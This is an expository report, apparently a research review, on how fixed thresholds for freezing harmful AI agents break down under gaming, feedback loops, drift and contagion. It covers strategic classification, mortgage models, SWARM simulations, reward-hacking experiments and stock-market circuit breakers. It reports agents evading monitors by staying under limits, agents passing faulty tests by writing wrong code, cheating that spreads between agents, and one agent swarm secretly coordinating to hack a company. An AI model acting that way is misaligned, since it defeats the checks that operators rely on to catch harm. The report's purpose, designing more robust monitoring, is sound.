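In the previous section's example, the two bell curves had means of 0 and 2.5, and the threshold was 1.645. Suppose harmful agents, still one in ten, respond to the threshold with an easy trick that lowers their measured score by 0.5, such as cancelling a job just before the checker rejects it and resubmitting it as a new one. Detection falls from 80% to 64%. The result is the same if only the agents that need the trick use it, because it changes the outcome only for those that would have scored between 1.645 and 2.145.

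The operator can restore 80% detection by lowering the limit to 1.145, but this raises the false alarm rate from 5% to 12.6%, even though harmless agents have not changed. Per thousand agents, the lower limit flags nearly 70 more harmless ones, about four for each additional harmful agent it catches. If harmful agents then reduce their scores by another 0.5 and the operator lowers the limit by the same amount, the false alarm rate reaches 26%.

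Restoring the old detection rate may not minimize the loss. If a miss is five times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold with the lowest loss after the trick is 1.29. The loss there is 208 units per thousand agents, compared with 139 at the best threshold before the trick, so recalibration cannot bring the loss back down to its earlier minimum.

Harmless agents close to the limit may also start using the trick to avoid being frozen. If every agent does so, all scores fall by 0.5, and setting the limit at 1.145 restores the original rates of 80% and 5%. The agents then all spend effort on the trick without behaving any better.

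### A game with a published rule

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt et al., 2015) models this contest as a formal game between a Jury and a Contestant. The Jury publishes a rule that accepts or rejects cases. The Contestant sees the rule and can alter a case, at a cost, to get a better verdict. The Jury knows what alterations cost, so it can choose the rule that works best after the Contestant has responded. In the example above, an operator who wanted 80% detection and foresaw the trick would set the limit at 1.145 from the start.

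For a natural class of cost functions, the Jury can provably find a rule that gets close to the best achievable result, even if it has to learn from labelled examples. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that finding the best rule is computationally intractable without such restrictions on the cost function.

Testing a new threshold on old records is also harder when agents respond to the threshold. Chen, Liu and Podimata (2019), in *Learning Strategy-Aware Linear Classifiers*, compare two ways of judging a series of rules in hindsight. One measures how much better a single fixed rule would have done on the recorded cases. The other also accounts for how agents would have responded to that rule. They prove that in the worst case, an operator can do nearly as well as possible by one measure and badly by the other. A new threshold may therefore do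 well on last month's logs and fail in use, because the logs contain responses to the old threshold.

The outcome also depends on who adapts faster. In the model of *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (2021), the side that adapts more slowly leads, because it can choose its behavior knowing that the other side will respond. An operator who changes the rule more slowly than agents adapt to it therefore leads, and one who changes it faster follows. In one version, with a standard statistical classifier and agents who want the best possible score, both sides prefer the outcome in which the agents lead.

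### Rules that shape their own data

A rule can affect its data even when no one behaves strategically. A bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) provides a general framework for such cases. In it, θ is the rule and D(θ) is the distribution of signals and outcomes that results when the rule is in use. Ordinary calibration assumes that D(θ) is the same for every θ.

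Let R(θ, φ) be the average loss from judging cases by rule θ when the data come from D(φ), the distribution under rule φ. A rule θ is stable if no alternative θ′ would do better on the data that θ produces:

R(θ, θ) ≤ R(θ′, θ) for every θ′.

It is optimal if no alternative would do better on the data that the alternative itself would produce:

R(θ, θ) ≤ R(θ′, θ′) for every θ′.

Recalibrating on current data can lead an operator to a stable rule, but not necessarily an optimal one. An example from Perdomo and colleagues, with numbers added here, shows the difference. Suppose 70% of jobs by agents with good records would succeed if nobody published a forecast. A high forecast attracts easier jobs, so each percentage point that the forecast exceeds 50% raises the success rate by 0.2 points. A forecast of 70% therefore leads to 74% success. The operator updates the forecast to 74%, success rises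 to 74.8%, and the process settles at 75%, where the forecast is both stable and accurate.

The forecast with the lowest average squared error is 83%, although only 77% of jobs then succeed. It is less accurate, but it reduces the total error by making success more certain. For agents with bad records, the effect is reversed, and the optimal forecast makes them fail slightly more often than the stable one does. Because a rule is optimal only for the loss it minimises, an operator who wants less harm has to include harm in the loss as well as forecasting errors.

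Perdomo and colleagues also prove when repeated retraining settles down. In each round, the operator collects data under the current rule, finds the best rule for those data and puts it into use. The process converges to a single stable rule if

ε < γ / β.

The constant ε measures how strongly the data respond to the rule. It is the farthest the distribution can move per unit of change in θ, measured by the average shift in the data needed to turn the old distribution into the new one. The constant γ measures how sharply the loss rises as the rule moves away from the best one for given data, and β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change when the rule or the data change. In words, retraining settles if agents react weakly to a change in the rule compared with how firmly the data determine the best rule.

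Each round multiplies the remaining distance to the stable rule by at most εβ/γ. If that factor is 0.5, a rule that starts 0.8 away will be within 0.4 after one round and 0.2 after two. When each round uses a limited sample, the guarantee for retraining requires ε below half of γ/β. When the reaction is weak, the stable rule is also close to the optimal one, provided the loss does not change too abruptly with the data.

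If the condition fails, retraining may still converge, but it can also cycle forever. In the simplest example, the operator forecasts a number between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 0 if the forecast is at least one half and 1 otherwise. A marketplace could behave this way if the operator inspected only when it forecast high harm, inspections prevented all harm, and everyone cheated without them. The operator would forecast 1, see no harm, switch to 0, see nothing but harm, and switch back. A constant forecast of one half would reduce the squared error from 1, the maximum, to 1/4, but an operator who fits each forecast to the latest data would not stay there.

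Two assumptions limit how far the theorem applies to a marketplace. First, the loss has to change smoothly. A loss used to train a risk score can meet this condition, but a count of missed and mistaken freezes does not, because it jumps when a score crosses the limit. Second, a given rule has to produce the same distribution whenever the operator uses it, which rules out cases where new models or tools appear or agents learn over time. The accompanying test is a simulation that combines real credit records with modelled responses. An operator would not normally know ε in advance.

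### Several operators at once

Agents can work on more than one marketplace, so one operator's threshold can change another operator's data. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) covers work by Piliouras and Yu in which several learners share one population. Depending on the conditions, the learners' retraining can converge or become chaotic. An operator might see its signal fluctuate even though its rule is sound.

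*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) offers a more reassuring result for cases where every operator updates with a no-regret method, meaning that its average loss approaches that of the best fixed rule on the data it has seen. The full history of the operators' rules is then stable in one sense. If all of them picked the same past date at random and used their rules from that date, none could do better on average by switching to one fixed rule, judged on the data this mixture produces. The result doesn't give any operator a single threshold to keep, and competing marketplaces are unlikely to coordinate their dates.

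Other recent work makes stable rules easier to find. For several learners, *Towards Performatively Stable Equilibria in Decision-Dependent Games for Arbitrary Data Distribution Maps* (2025) drops one of the usual smoothness assumptions. For a single learner, *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) presents a method that needs exponentially fewer trial deployments than earlier work and allows the data to respond abruptly to the deployed rule. Fewer trials would matter on a marketplace because each trial freezes real agents under a rule that may be bad.

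Stability is still a modest goal. The 2023 review *Performative Prediction* compares stable rules to echo chambers because the data they produce never contradict them. To check whether a rule is stable, it suggests collecting data under that rule, fitting the best rule to those data, and seeing whether the new rule does any better. A threshold could pass this check even if it had driven cheating into forms that neither the score nor the operator's investigations could detect.

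### When lenders stopped asking

The main empirical case comes from American mortgages. *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2009) examines subprime home loans, which go mostly to borrowers with recent credit trouble, issued from 1997 to 2006. Over that period, the share of these loans that lenders securitised, or sold to investors instead of keeping, rose from about 30% to almost 85%. Investors could see a borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the value of the house, but not what a loan officer might learn in an interview, such as that the borrower was likely to lose their job. A lender who plans to sell a loan has much less reason to find this out than one who keeps it.

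Interest rates changed as this explanation predicts. In 1997, the credit score and loan-to-value ratio explained about 3% of the variation in rates. By 2006 they explained almost 50%, which suggests that lenders were using little else.

Rajan and colleagues fitted a model of default within two years to loans issued from 1997 to 2000, then applied it to later loans. The model predicted that about 6% of loans issued in 2004 would default, but 13.9% did. On average, its predictions were too low by 14.7 percentage points for 2005 loans and 25.5 points for 2006 loans. Refitting the model each year on all earlier loans reduced these errors to 8.3 and 15.1 points. As a check, they fitted models to the earliest loans and used them to predict defaults on poorly documented loans from 1999 and 2000, when securitisation was still low. The average error was close to zero.

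The same credit score came to mean a higher risk because lenders stopped collecting information that had kept some bad loans out of the original data. This could happen without borrowers faking anything. An agent marketplace could have the same problem if it paid outside firms to vet new agents and judged the firms only by the agents' risk scores. The firms would have little reason to check anything not recorded in the score.

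Falling house prices explain much of the model's error, but not all of it. The model already predicted too few defaults on loans from 2001 to 2004, which were too early for prices to have fallen during their first two years. For later loans, the researchers gave the yearly refitted model the actual future path of house prices in each state. This reduced the error from 8.3 to 4.9 points for 2005 loans and from 15.1 to 6.1 points for 2006 loans.

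They also considered whether cheaper funding had led lenders to accept riskier borrowers. Lenders would have charged those borrowers more, which would have widened the spread of interest rates at a given credit score, but the spread narrowed. If borrowers had manipulated their credit scores, the scores should have dropped soon after the loan, especially among low scorers, for whom the prediction errors were largest, but such drops were more common among high scorers.

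Other economists put more weight on house prices. Gerardi, Lehnert and colleagues (2009) find that someone who knew how prices would move from 2005 onwards could have forecast a large rise in foreclosures from earlier loans. Foote, Gerardi and Willen attribute the bad decisions of borrowers and investors to overoptimism about house prices. Bajari and colleagues find that falling prices and worsening loan quality both drove defaults.

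*Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?* (Kiefer and Mayock, 2020) poses a more direct challenge. Using millions of loans, Kiefer and Mayock trained a separate model on each year from 2004 to 2016 and tested it on every other year. The model trained on 2006 loans predicted 37% too few defaults on home purchase loans from 2007. When it was given the actual future path of house prices, interest rates and unemployment, it still predicted 12% too few. The kind of securitisation that Rajan and colleagues studied collapsed around 2008, but the models kept failing. Even with the actual economic data, the model trained on 2009 loans predicted 42% too many defaults on purchase loans from 2015. A more flexible machine learning method usually did worse.

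The pattern of the default models' errors is better evidence of response shift than the failure itself, because such models can fail without a change in lenders' incentives. The errors were largest for borrowers with low credit scores and, from 2003, for loans with little documentation, the two groups where a lender's private knowledge matters most. But Rajan and colleagues had no data on how many loans each lender sold, and their sample contained only loans that lenders did sell, so they were comparing periods in which much else changed. Lenders' responses probably caused part of the error, but these studies do not establish how much.

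### Better conduct or better disguise

Some responses to a threshold are ones the operator intended. An operator limits rejected work partly to get agents to do better work, for example by checking their translations before submitting them. Theory often leaves this possibility out. Perdomo and colleagues' credit simulation assumes, as is conventional in research on strategic classification, that borrowers can change their recorded features but not their chance of default, so no response can be a real improvement.

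As in the previous section, the alarm count alone cannot show whether harmful agents have reformed or are disguising themselves. The table compares two cases from the two-curve example, both with the original threshold. In the first, harmful agents hide 0.5 of their score. In the second, a fifth of the harmful agents reform and start to score like harmless ones.

| | Flagged per thousand | Harmful per thousand | Harmful share of unflagged agents |
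|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 125 | 100 | 2.2% |
| Disguise | 109 | 100 | 4.1% |
| Improvement | 110 | 80 | 1.8% |

Alarms fall by about an eighth in both cases. A cluster of scores just below the limit would not distinguish them either, because an honest agent may also improve just enough to avoid a freeze.

The operator needs a random audit that measures harm directly, using evidence that does not enter the score. Among 500 unflagged agents, auditors would expect to find about 11 harmful ones before either change, 9 after the improvement and 20 after the disguise. An audit of this size would usually expose the disguise but couldn't confirm the improvement. To confirm the improvement, the operator should sample from all agents, flagged or not. A sample of 1,000 would then contain about 80 harmful agents instead of 100, a difference roughly twice the chance variation in one such sample.

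A fall in harm could still have another cause, such as a better model that many agents adopted in the same month. The operator could isolate the effect of a new limit by applying it to a randomly chosen half of the agents and auditing both halves. If harm falls more in the half with the new limit, the limit has probably improved conduct. If only the scores fall more in that half, the agents or their owners have probably learned to lower the scores without reducing harm.

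## What do simulated and real populations of AI agents show?

Testing a new limit on a live marketplace means freezing real agents, so simulation is a less disruptive place to start. Aiersilan and Savitt built SWARM to simulate small populations of agents under circuit breakers, taxes, audits and reputation rules, and to measure how each rule affects harm and the agents' combined earnings. Most of these agents follow fixed scripts. Experiments with language models cover narrower questions, but they show how unscripted agents respond to rules and to each other.

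### How SWARM scores an interaction

In SWARM, one agent proposes an interaction and another accepts or refuses it. Each interaction gets a raw score v between −1 and 1:

v = 0.4 × task progress + 0.2 × rework term + 0.2 × checker term + 0.2 × engagement.

Task progress and engagement (whether the other party becomes more or less involved) both run from −1 to 1. The rework term is 2 × 0.3ʳ − 1, where r counts the times the work came back for revision. It equals 1 with no revisions, −0.4 after one and −0.82 after two. The checker term is the average of 2 × 0.4ᶜ − 1 and 2 × 0.5ᵐ − 1, where c counts rejections by an automatic checker and m counts flags for misusing a tool. One rejection lowers this term from 1 to 0.4.

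The simulator then converts the raw score into a soft label, p:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−2v)).

Toxicity is the average of 1 − p over all accepted interactions. A perfect interaction still has a toxicity of 0.12, and the worst possible one has 0.88. A toxicity limit of 0.35 corresponds to a raw score of about 0.31.

Aiersilan and Savitt chose the weights and the factor of 2 themselves, and they acknowledge real use would require calibration against cases labelled by people. A toxicity of 0.35 therefore does not mean 35% of interactions do harm. Some reported numbers also conflict with the formula. For example, an appendix lists an average p of 0.098 for adversarial agents, although p cannot fall below 0.119.

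### Five limits for one circuit breaker

The study has seven scenarios, each with five to ten agents. Each scenario lasts 20 epochs of 15 steps, and Aiersilan and Savitt ran each one five times with different random seeds. Honest agents try to complete their tasks, opportunistic ones take quick profits, deceptive ones inflate their scores without doing useful work, and adversarial ones try to cause harm. The circuit breaker freezes an agent for a set number of epochs if its running toxicity passes the limit or it accumulates too many violations.

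The most relevant experiment varies only the circuit breaker's limit. Its result with the limit at 0.35 is identical to the "strict governance" scenario's, so it evidently uses the same population of three honest agents, two opportunistic, one deceptive and one adversarial. Welfare is the agents' total payoff.

| Toxicity limit | Toxicity | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.335 | 38.2 |
| 0.35 | 0.300 | 108.5 |
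| 0.50 | 0.333 | 143.9 |
| 0.65 | 0.327 | 147.0 |
| 0.80 | 0.327 | 147.0 |

A limit of 0.35 gives the lowest toxicity, and only its advantage over the other four limits is large compared with the variation between runs. The results for 0.65 and 0.80 are identical to the last reported digit, so at those settings the breaker either froze the same agents at the same times or never tripped.

Aiersilan and Savitt say the low limits reduce welfare a lot for a minimal gain in safety. However, toxicity was higher at a limit of 0.20 than at any other setting, probably because this limit freezes honest agents. The formula gives a toxicity of 0.19 for an honest agent with typical task progress of 0.8, neutral engagement and no complaints, and the appendix reports an average of 0.26 for honest agents. Once some honest agents are frozen, other kinds of agent account for more of the remaining trade.

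The sweep also gives a rough idea of how much drift could lower welfare. If every agent's measured toxicity rose by 0.15 while its conduct stayed the same, a limit of 0.35 would freeze roughly the same agents that a limit of 0.20 froze before. In the sweep, welfare was 65% lower with a limit of 0.20 than with a limit of 0.35.

### A stricter checker

A routine upgrade could cause a shift of that size. For example, an agent that makes task progress of 0.5 on every job, with neutral engagement and no revisions or rejections, has a raw score of 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2 + 0 = 0.6, so p is 0.77 and toxicity is 0.23. The operator then installs a stricter checker, which rejects each job once and sends it back for one revision. The rework term drops to −0.4 and the checker term to 0.4. The raw score is now 0.2 − 0.08 + 0.08 = 0.2, so p is 0.60 and toxicity is 0.40. A circuit breaker set at a toxicity of 0.35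 freezes the agent, although its work is as good as before.

Because running toxicity is an average, the agent crosses the limit once the new checker rejects about 70% of its jobs. When the freeze ends, the agent faces the same checker and will probably cross the limit again.

Raising the limit only partly solves the problem, because in SWARM's formula the first rejection and revision count more than later ones. The table compares this agent with a careless one that makes the same task progress but already had one rejection and one revision per job. The stricter checker adds one of each for both agents.

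| | Toxicity, old checker | Toxicity, stricter checker |
|---|---|---|
| Careful agent | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| Careless agent | 0.40 | 0.47 |

The old limit separated the two agents but now freezes both. A limit of 0.43 would separate them again, but the gap between them has shrunk from 0.17 to 0.06, so ordinary variation would put more agents on the wrong side of the limit.

The arbitrary factor of 2 also affects this result. With a factor of 1, the careful agent's toxicity would have been slightly above 0.35 before the new checker arrived. An operator who used this study's 0.35 limit without its exact formula could freeze good agents from the first day.

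### Did strict governance fail?

Aiersilan and Savitt's best-known claim is that strict governance reduced welfare by 40% without making the system safer. Welfare was 108.5 in the strict scenario and 181.4 in an ungoverned baseline, while toxicity was 0.300 in both.

But the two scenarios had different agents and payoffs. The baseline had three honest agents, an opportunist and a deceptive agent. The strict scenario added another opportunist and an adversary. It also raised the payoff from a beneficial interaction from 2 units to 2.5, the parties' loss from a harmful one from 1 to 1.5, and the wider harm from 2 to 3. If a worse population had the same toxicity as the baseline, the strict rules may have worked.

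Running the same seven agents with and without the rules would show the rules' effect. The circuit-breaker sweep is the closest to this test because it changes only the limit. Tightening the limit from 0.80 to 0.35 reduced welfare by 26% and toxicity by 8%. The lower toxicity is a safety gain, but whether it justifies the lost welfare depends on how much the harm matters.

The other rules did worse in this population. Raising a transaction tax from zero to 30% nearly halved welfare and slightly increased toxicity, from 0.294 to 0.313. Auditing half of all interactions instead of none left toxicity almost unchanged. This is weak evidence about whether audits deter bad conduct, because the agents mostly accept penalties and carry on as before, as Aiersilan and Savitt acknowledge.

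Another sweep charged the agents for a growing share of the harm they caused, from none to all of it. Their behavior did not change as the charge rose. Toxicity was exactly 0.3150 at all six settings, while welfare fell from 262 to −67.

The negative figure may also subtract the harm twice. This happens at the full charge if both parties to an interaction pay the same share, as they do in the one scenario that specifies it, because each then pays for all of the harm. At half the charge, which subtracts the harm once, welfare was still 97.

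### Agents that aim for the limit

One scenario does include three "threshold dancers", agents that try to avoid the breaker by staying just inside its limit, alongside two honest agents and three cautious ones that copy how others treat them. It had the highest welfare of the seven scenarios, at 354.8. Its toxicity was 0.353, and it failed the study's safety and activity criteria with all five seeds. Aiersilan and Savitt conclude that yes-or-no limits create boundaries that agents can exploit.

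The descriptions of this scenario contradict each other. In the discussion, the dancers stay just below a limit of about 0.35, but the configuration tables list the limit as 0.80. An agent with a toxicity of 0.35 would not have been near that limit. In the appendix, dancers aim for a soft label p slightly above the limit. If the limit is 0.80, their toxicity would be just under 0.20, which is lower than the reported average for honest agents. The scenario may therefore show only that a breaker set at 0.80 rarely trips. It is weak evidence that agents learn to stay under a known limit, though they may well do so.

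The high welfare is also misleading, because it leaves out wider harm that the agents in this scenario don't pay for. At this level of toxicity, the average accepted interaction has an expected surplus of 0.94 units for the two parties and does 0.71 units of wider harm. The SWARM project's website describes a similar artefact, in which populations with only 20% honest agents appeared to achieve 55% higher welfare than entirely honest ones. The advantage disappeared when agents paid for at least half of the harm they caused. An operator who used total earnings to choose a threshold could also overlook such harm.

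### Agents that adapt

In a companion experiment, Aiersilan and Savitt replaced a fixed threshold for accepting interactions with an adaptive one, while charging agents in full for harm. Toxicity fell by 34% and welfare rose by 137%. Some of the improvement may have come from the agents themselves, because the discussion links the recovery in welfare to learning agents that improved their work after a rejection. The reported effect size is more than eleven standard deviations, probably because the simulation contains much less randomness than a real marketplace would.

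None of the reported sweeps in this experiment changes the signals' distribution or meaning partway through a run, so they don't show how an adaptive threshold handles drift. The nearest case is a simulated agent that optimised itself to save money. Over 20 epochs and 579 interactions, it cut its costs by 98% and its quality declined, but it kept passing yes-or-no tests. The soft labels fell along with quality, which revealed the decline. They would have been less useful if the agent had learned to keep them high.

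A few companion tests used language models, all now old. Agents running on Llama 3.1 8B had an average soft label of 0.752, almost the same as the scripted agents, but made eight times as many proposals. This could matter for a breaker that also counts violations, because the Llama agents would reach its limit eight times sooner if both groups broke rules at the same rate per proposal.

In another test, Claude agents with instructions to prioritise safety had slightly higher toxicity scores than others because their cautious wording lowered their cooperation scores. If many owners added such instructions, measured risk would rise across the marketplace even though the agents had become more careful.

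### When adversaries multiply

The study's scenarios also differ in how many agents are adversarial, which is relevant to base-rate shift. SWARM's software page reports that, across 11 scenarios, the simulated economy collapsed at a threshold between 37.5% and 50% adversarial agents. Tuning the rules delayed the collapse but did not prevent it. The project's website gives the threshold as 50%.

In a population of eight agents, the range is the difference between three adversaries and four. In Aiersilan and Savitt's "red team" scenario, four of the eight agents are adversarial, and two of those behave well for a while after a freeze before returning to exploitation. Trading eventually stops altogether, which Aiersilan and Savitt attribute to the safety rules shutting the system down. Another scenario, with three adversaries among eight agents, has early spikes in toxicity, but they report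 no shutdown. The two scenarios also differ in their other agents and rules, so the extra adversary may not be the only cause of the shutdown.

Average toxicity in the red-team scenario was 0.308, barely above the baseline's 0.300. An operator watching only that average would have had little warning that the market was about to stop. If larger simulations confirm the pattern, a gradual shift in the base rate could have a sudden effect, and a circuit breaker could contribute by freezing so many agents that trade can't continue.

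### A simulation of drift itself

Unlike SWARM, which keeps the signals' meaning fixed, *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) models agents whose behaviour changes over long use without any update to the underlying model. One proposed cause is that an agent's earlier outputs stay in its record, so a small error or habit can reinforce itself.

Rath combines twelve measures into a stability index from 0 to 1, including how similar an agent's answers are to its earlier ones, which tools it uses and how often people have to step in. The first 20 interactions provide the baseline, and the index covers a moving window of 50. Rath counts an agent as drifting when the index stays below 0.75 for three windows in a row, so this threshold is fixed too.

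In a simulation of 847 workflows that imitates GPT-4 and Claude 3 models, the index first fell below 0.85 after a median of 73 interactions. Task success was 87.3% in stable systems and 50.6% in drifted ones, a relative fall of 42%. The labels for correct answers are also synthetic. Readers could easily mistake the simulated rates for field observations, because the paper's list of limitations mentions data from financial services and observation windows of up to 18 months.

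Some of the results also follow from the definitions. Systems count as drifted when their index is low, and the index includes the rate of human intervention, so drifted systems will tend to need more interventions. Rath reports about three times as many. The study is more useful as a list of things to monitor than as an estimate of how fast real agents drift. Even for monitoring, a stability index is limited because it detects change of any kind, so an agent would lose points for switching to a better tool.

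### One reviewer, three models

A model update is easier to study with real agents, because researchers can keep a rule fixed and swap the model. Fei, Guo and Xiao (2026), in *When Agents Evolve, Institutions Follow*, organised teams of agents using structures based on seven historical governments. They ran each structure on the models MiniMax M2.5, Kimi K2.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

One arrangement copies the central government of Tang China. A planner drafts a proposal, a reviewer approves it or sends it back, and six agents carry out the approved plan. On 23 short tasks involving tools, such as managing a calendar or drafting an email, this team scored 88.2% with MiniMax, the best result for that model. It scored 27.2% with Gemini, the worst result for that model, and 21.6% with Kimi. Each model did best with a different arrangement.

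With Kimi, the reviewer rejected some proposals up to 15 times in a row. On 18 of the 23 tasks, the team used up its 32 steps without an approval. The researchers' software has an optional safeguard that forces approval after a set number of rejections, but this would end the loop by letting through work the reviewer had refused.

With Gemini, the team also failed often, but without long loops. It averaged 5.6 steps, about the same as the successful MiniMax team, and scored zero on 15 tasks. If an operator had tuned an alarm on Kimi teams, where repeated rejections usually accompanied failure, it would have missed most of the failures after a switch to Gemini. This is an example of concept shift, because a low rejection count indicated success with one model but often failure with another.

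The best arrangement also changed with the task. On 104 longer tasks, a simple chain of agents without a reviewer did best with all three models, and the gap between the best and worst arrangements shrank from around 60 percentage points to between 8 and 12.

Fei and colleagues ran each combination of model, arrangement and task set once, so small differences could be chance. Kimi's average score was lower on the short tasks (23.5%) than on the supposedly harder long ones (51.0%). The researchers say this is because the two sets test different abilities, but a technical problem with the short tasks may have contributed. The experiment measured task success, so a safety rule might transfer between models better or worse than these arrangements did.

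The size of a group can change a signal as well. In an experiment published in August 2026, Anthropic let swarms of agents build computer games for 12 hours. As swarm size rose from 10 agents to 80, the share of proposed code changes accepted into the shared program fell, and it fell steeply with Claude Sonnet 4.6. An operator who treated a low acceptance rate as a sign of a poor agent would flag more agents in a large swarm than in a small one, even if they all ran on the same model.

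### Cheating that spreads

Agents can also change each other's behaviour. Anderson concludes from recent incidents that the safety of individual agents often does not carry over to a group. In one of those incidents, a swarm of OpenAI agents secretly coordinated to hack another company. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, measured one way safety fails to carry over.

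Each agent in these 17 experiments received a programming problem with a test that expected a wrong answer. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the tests. An honest agent therefore had to fail the test or report it, while a cheating agent could pass it by writing code that returned the wrong answer.

The largest experiment used 12 networks of 256 agents, all running GPT-5.6 Luna. In each of five rounds, every agent saw the code that its six neighbours submitted in the previous round. Vaid planted one agent that always cheated and 64 that always submitted correct code. When the planted honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

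Vaid also ran controlled experiments that changed only what agents saw, so the results can't be explained by other reasons neighbours might cheat together, such as having a problem that is easy to cheat on. Showing agents one accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% with Luna, from 17% to 58% with GPT-5.6 Terra and from 9% to 86% with the older GPT-4.1.

Contagion makes drift correlated, because the agents most likely to change next are those in contact with agents that already have. An operator who discovers one cheating agent therefore has good reason to inspect its contacts, even if their scores look normal. The earlier threshold, with its 80% detection rate and 5% false alarm rate, would miss 22 cheating agents per thousand when 11% cheat, and 60 per thousand when 30% do. A single threshold would also suit few of the agents. In the earlier example with two bell curves,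 if a miss is five times as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold is 0.70 for a group in which 44% cheat and 2.16 for a group in which 2% do.

Gradient Institute's *scaling sameness* warns that a monitor may mistake correlated failures for genuine agreement, because every agent confidently reaches the same conclusion and none reports a problem.

In Vaid's experiments, the obvious proxy signal, whether code was accepted, would mislead the operator. The system labelled code as accepted if it passed the visible tests, so it accepted successful cheats and rejected every correct solution. A reputation based on accepted work would rise for cheating agents and fall for honest ones, and the overall acceptance rate would rise as cheating spread.

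Telling agents how acceptance worked was enough to make some of them cheat. With no earlier submissions to copy, 30 of 68 agents cheated after reading a sentence explaining that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, compared with 4 of 68 who didn't see the sentence. The groups also differed slightly because the agents who saw the sentence worked alone and the others worked in teams, but in another experiment, agents working alone without the sentence rarely cheated. This response shift happened within a single session, without training or time to study the rule.

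Detecting a cheat did not stop others from copying it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. 172 agents then saw a cheat, nearly always marked as rejected, and 59 of them cheated too. Similarly, a circuit breaker that froze the original cheater but left its code in the shared record might not stop other agents from copying it. Warnings from honest agents worked better. In the large networks, the cheating rate after three rounds was 12% with warnings and 30% without them.

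Cheating depended heavily on both the model and the task. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated after seeing an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Claude models may not cheat less than others in different settings, since Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. When the agents in the large networks moved on to a second problem, with the same model and instructions, the base rate of rule-breaking fell from as high as 30% to zero across 3,055 submissions.

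Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, used only programming problems with one faulty test, and ran about 80% of the agents on a single model. It remains unknown how often a first cheat appears in a working marketplace and how far it spreads through other kinds of work.

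## What happened to fixed thresholds in markets, online platforms and law?

Experiments on AI agents last hours or weeks, so they can't show what happens to a threshold over years. Stock exchanges, rating systems and reporting laws have longer records. Like the evidence on mortgage default models, these records come from observing human institutions, usually by comparing periods in which other things also changed. But for the newest case, legal limits on the computing power used to train AI models, much of the evidence is still estimates and forecasts.

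### Price bands on 24 August 2015

US exchanges pause trading in a single stock when its price moves too far too fast. The price move is a proxy signal for a disorderly market, in which shares trade at prices that have little to do with the company's value. According to the SEC, the US securities regulator, the first version of the rule began as a pilot in June 2010 and paused trading for five minutes after a sharp move within a five-minute window. In May 2012 the SEC approved a replacement called limit up-limit down.

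The replacement sets a band around a reference price, which is normally the average trade price over the previous five minutes. For most stocks the band was 5% or 10% either side, depending mainly on the size of the company, and twice as wide for the first 15 minutes of the day. Nobody can trade outside the band. If the best quote stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, the exchange pauses trading for five minutes. Because the reference price follows recent trades, the band adjusts to slow drift without recalibration. It works worst at the start of the day, when there are no recent trades to follow.

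On 24 August 2015, fears about the Chinese economy triggered a worldwide sell-off. The TRADE's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* cites the SEC's finding that in the first 15 minutes, over a fifth of the companies in the S&P 500 index, and over two fifths of those in the NASDAQ-100, fell at least 10% below their previous close. Exchanges paused trading 1,278 times that day, in 471 stocks and funds, compared with an average of about 29 pauses a day in an earlier period.

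Many of the pauses hit exchange-traded funds, which trade like stocks but hold a basket of other securities. In *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, Gerig and Murphy trace these pauses to a spike in trading volume and the withdrawal of traders who normally stand ready to buy and sell. Funds that usually moved in step with the S&P 500 were more likely to be paused. Similarly, when one limit applies to many agents with correlated scores, they tend to reach it at around the same time.

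The reference price caused part of the trouble. Suppose a fund closed at $50 the day before and is still worth about that. In a nervous market, the first quotes might be a bid of $30 and an offer to sell at $50. If the opening auction produced no trade, the rule set the reference price at the midpoint, $40. With a 10% band, the fund could trade only between $36 and $44. A buyer willing to pay $50 could bid no more than $44, which no seller would accept, so after 15 seconds the exchange paused trading in the fund even though its value had not changed. In their own analysis, the exchanges found that most pauses occurred in securities with no opening trade.

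Since 18 July 2016, the reference price for securities with no opening trade has been the previous day's close. In the example, the band becomes $45 to $55 and the buyer can pay $50. The SEC's *Cornerstone Analysis of Long-Lasting Straddle States* (2017), a staff memo based on a consulting firm's work, found that pauses became less likely in these securities, but long one-sided blockages became more likely. In the example, the $30 bid is now outside the band, so nobody can sell to that bidder, although buyers can still trade at $50.

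About 98% of these blockages ended within five minutes, but on an average day between August 2014 and December 2016, 84 securities had a total of 141 longer ones, about five times the usual number of pauses. In 39% of the long blockages, the gap between the bid and the offer was wider than the whole band, which the staff saw as a possible sign that the bands are too narrow for such securities. Thirty securities had long blockages on more than 200 of the 609 days studied, so the standard band evidently didn't suit them at any time.

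The blockages may do little harm, since no trades occurred during more than three quarters of the long ones, perhaps because nobody wanted to trade. But counting only pauses would overstate how well the repair worked. An exchange could end a long blockage by declaring a pause, but none had ever done so. In 2019, the SEC made the scheme permanent, dropped the double-width band at the open and required the exchanges to regularly assess how the bands perform.

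An operator could copy this design by comparing each agent with its own recent average, but the same gap would appear whenever an agent had no recent record, such as just after a model update. The operator would have to choose between the old record, which may be stale, and the first few new results, which may be noise. Stock markets have an advantage because a mistaken price usually becomes obvious within minutes instead of weeks.

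### China's four days with a market-wide breaker

On 4 January 2016, the first trading day of the year, China began using a circuit breaker for its whole stock market. A 5% move in the CSI 300, an index of large companies, stopped trading for 15 minutes. A 7% move closed the market for the day. The index reached both limits that afternoon. On 7 January it reached both again within half an hour of the opening. The regulator suspended the rule from the next day, after it had been in force for four trading days.

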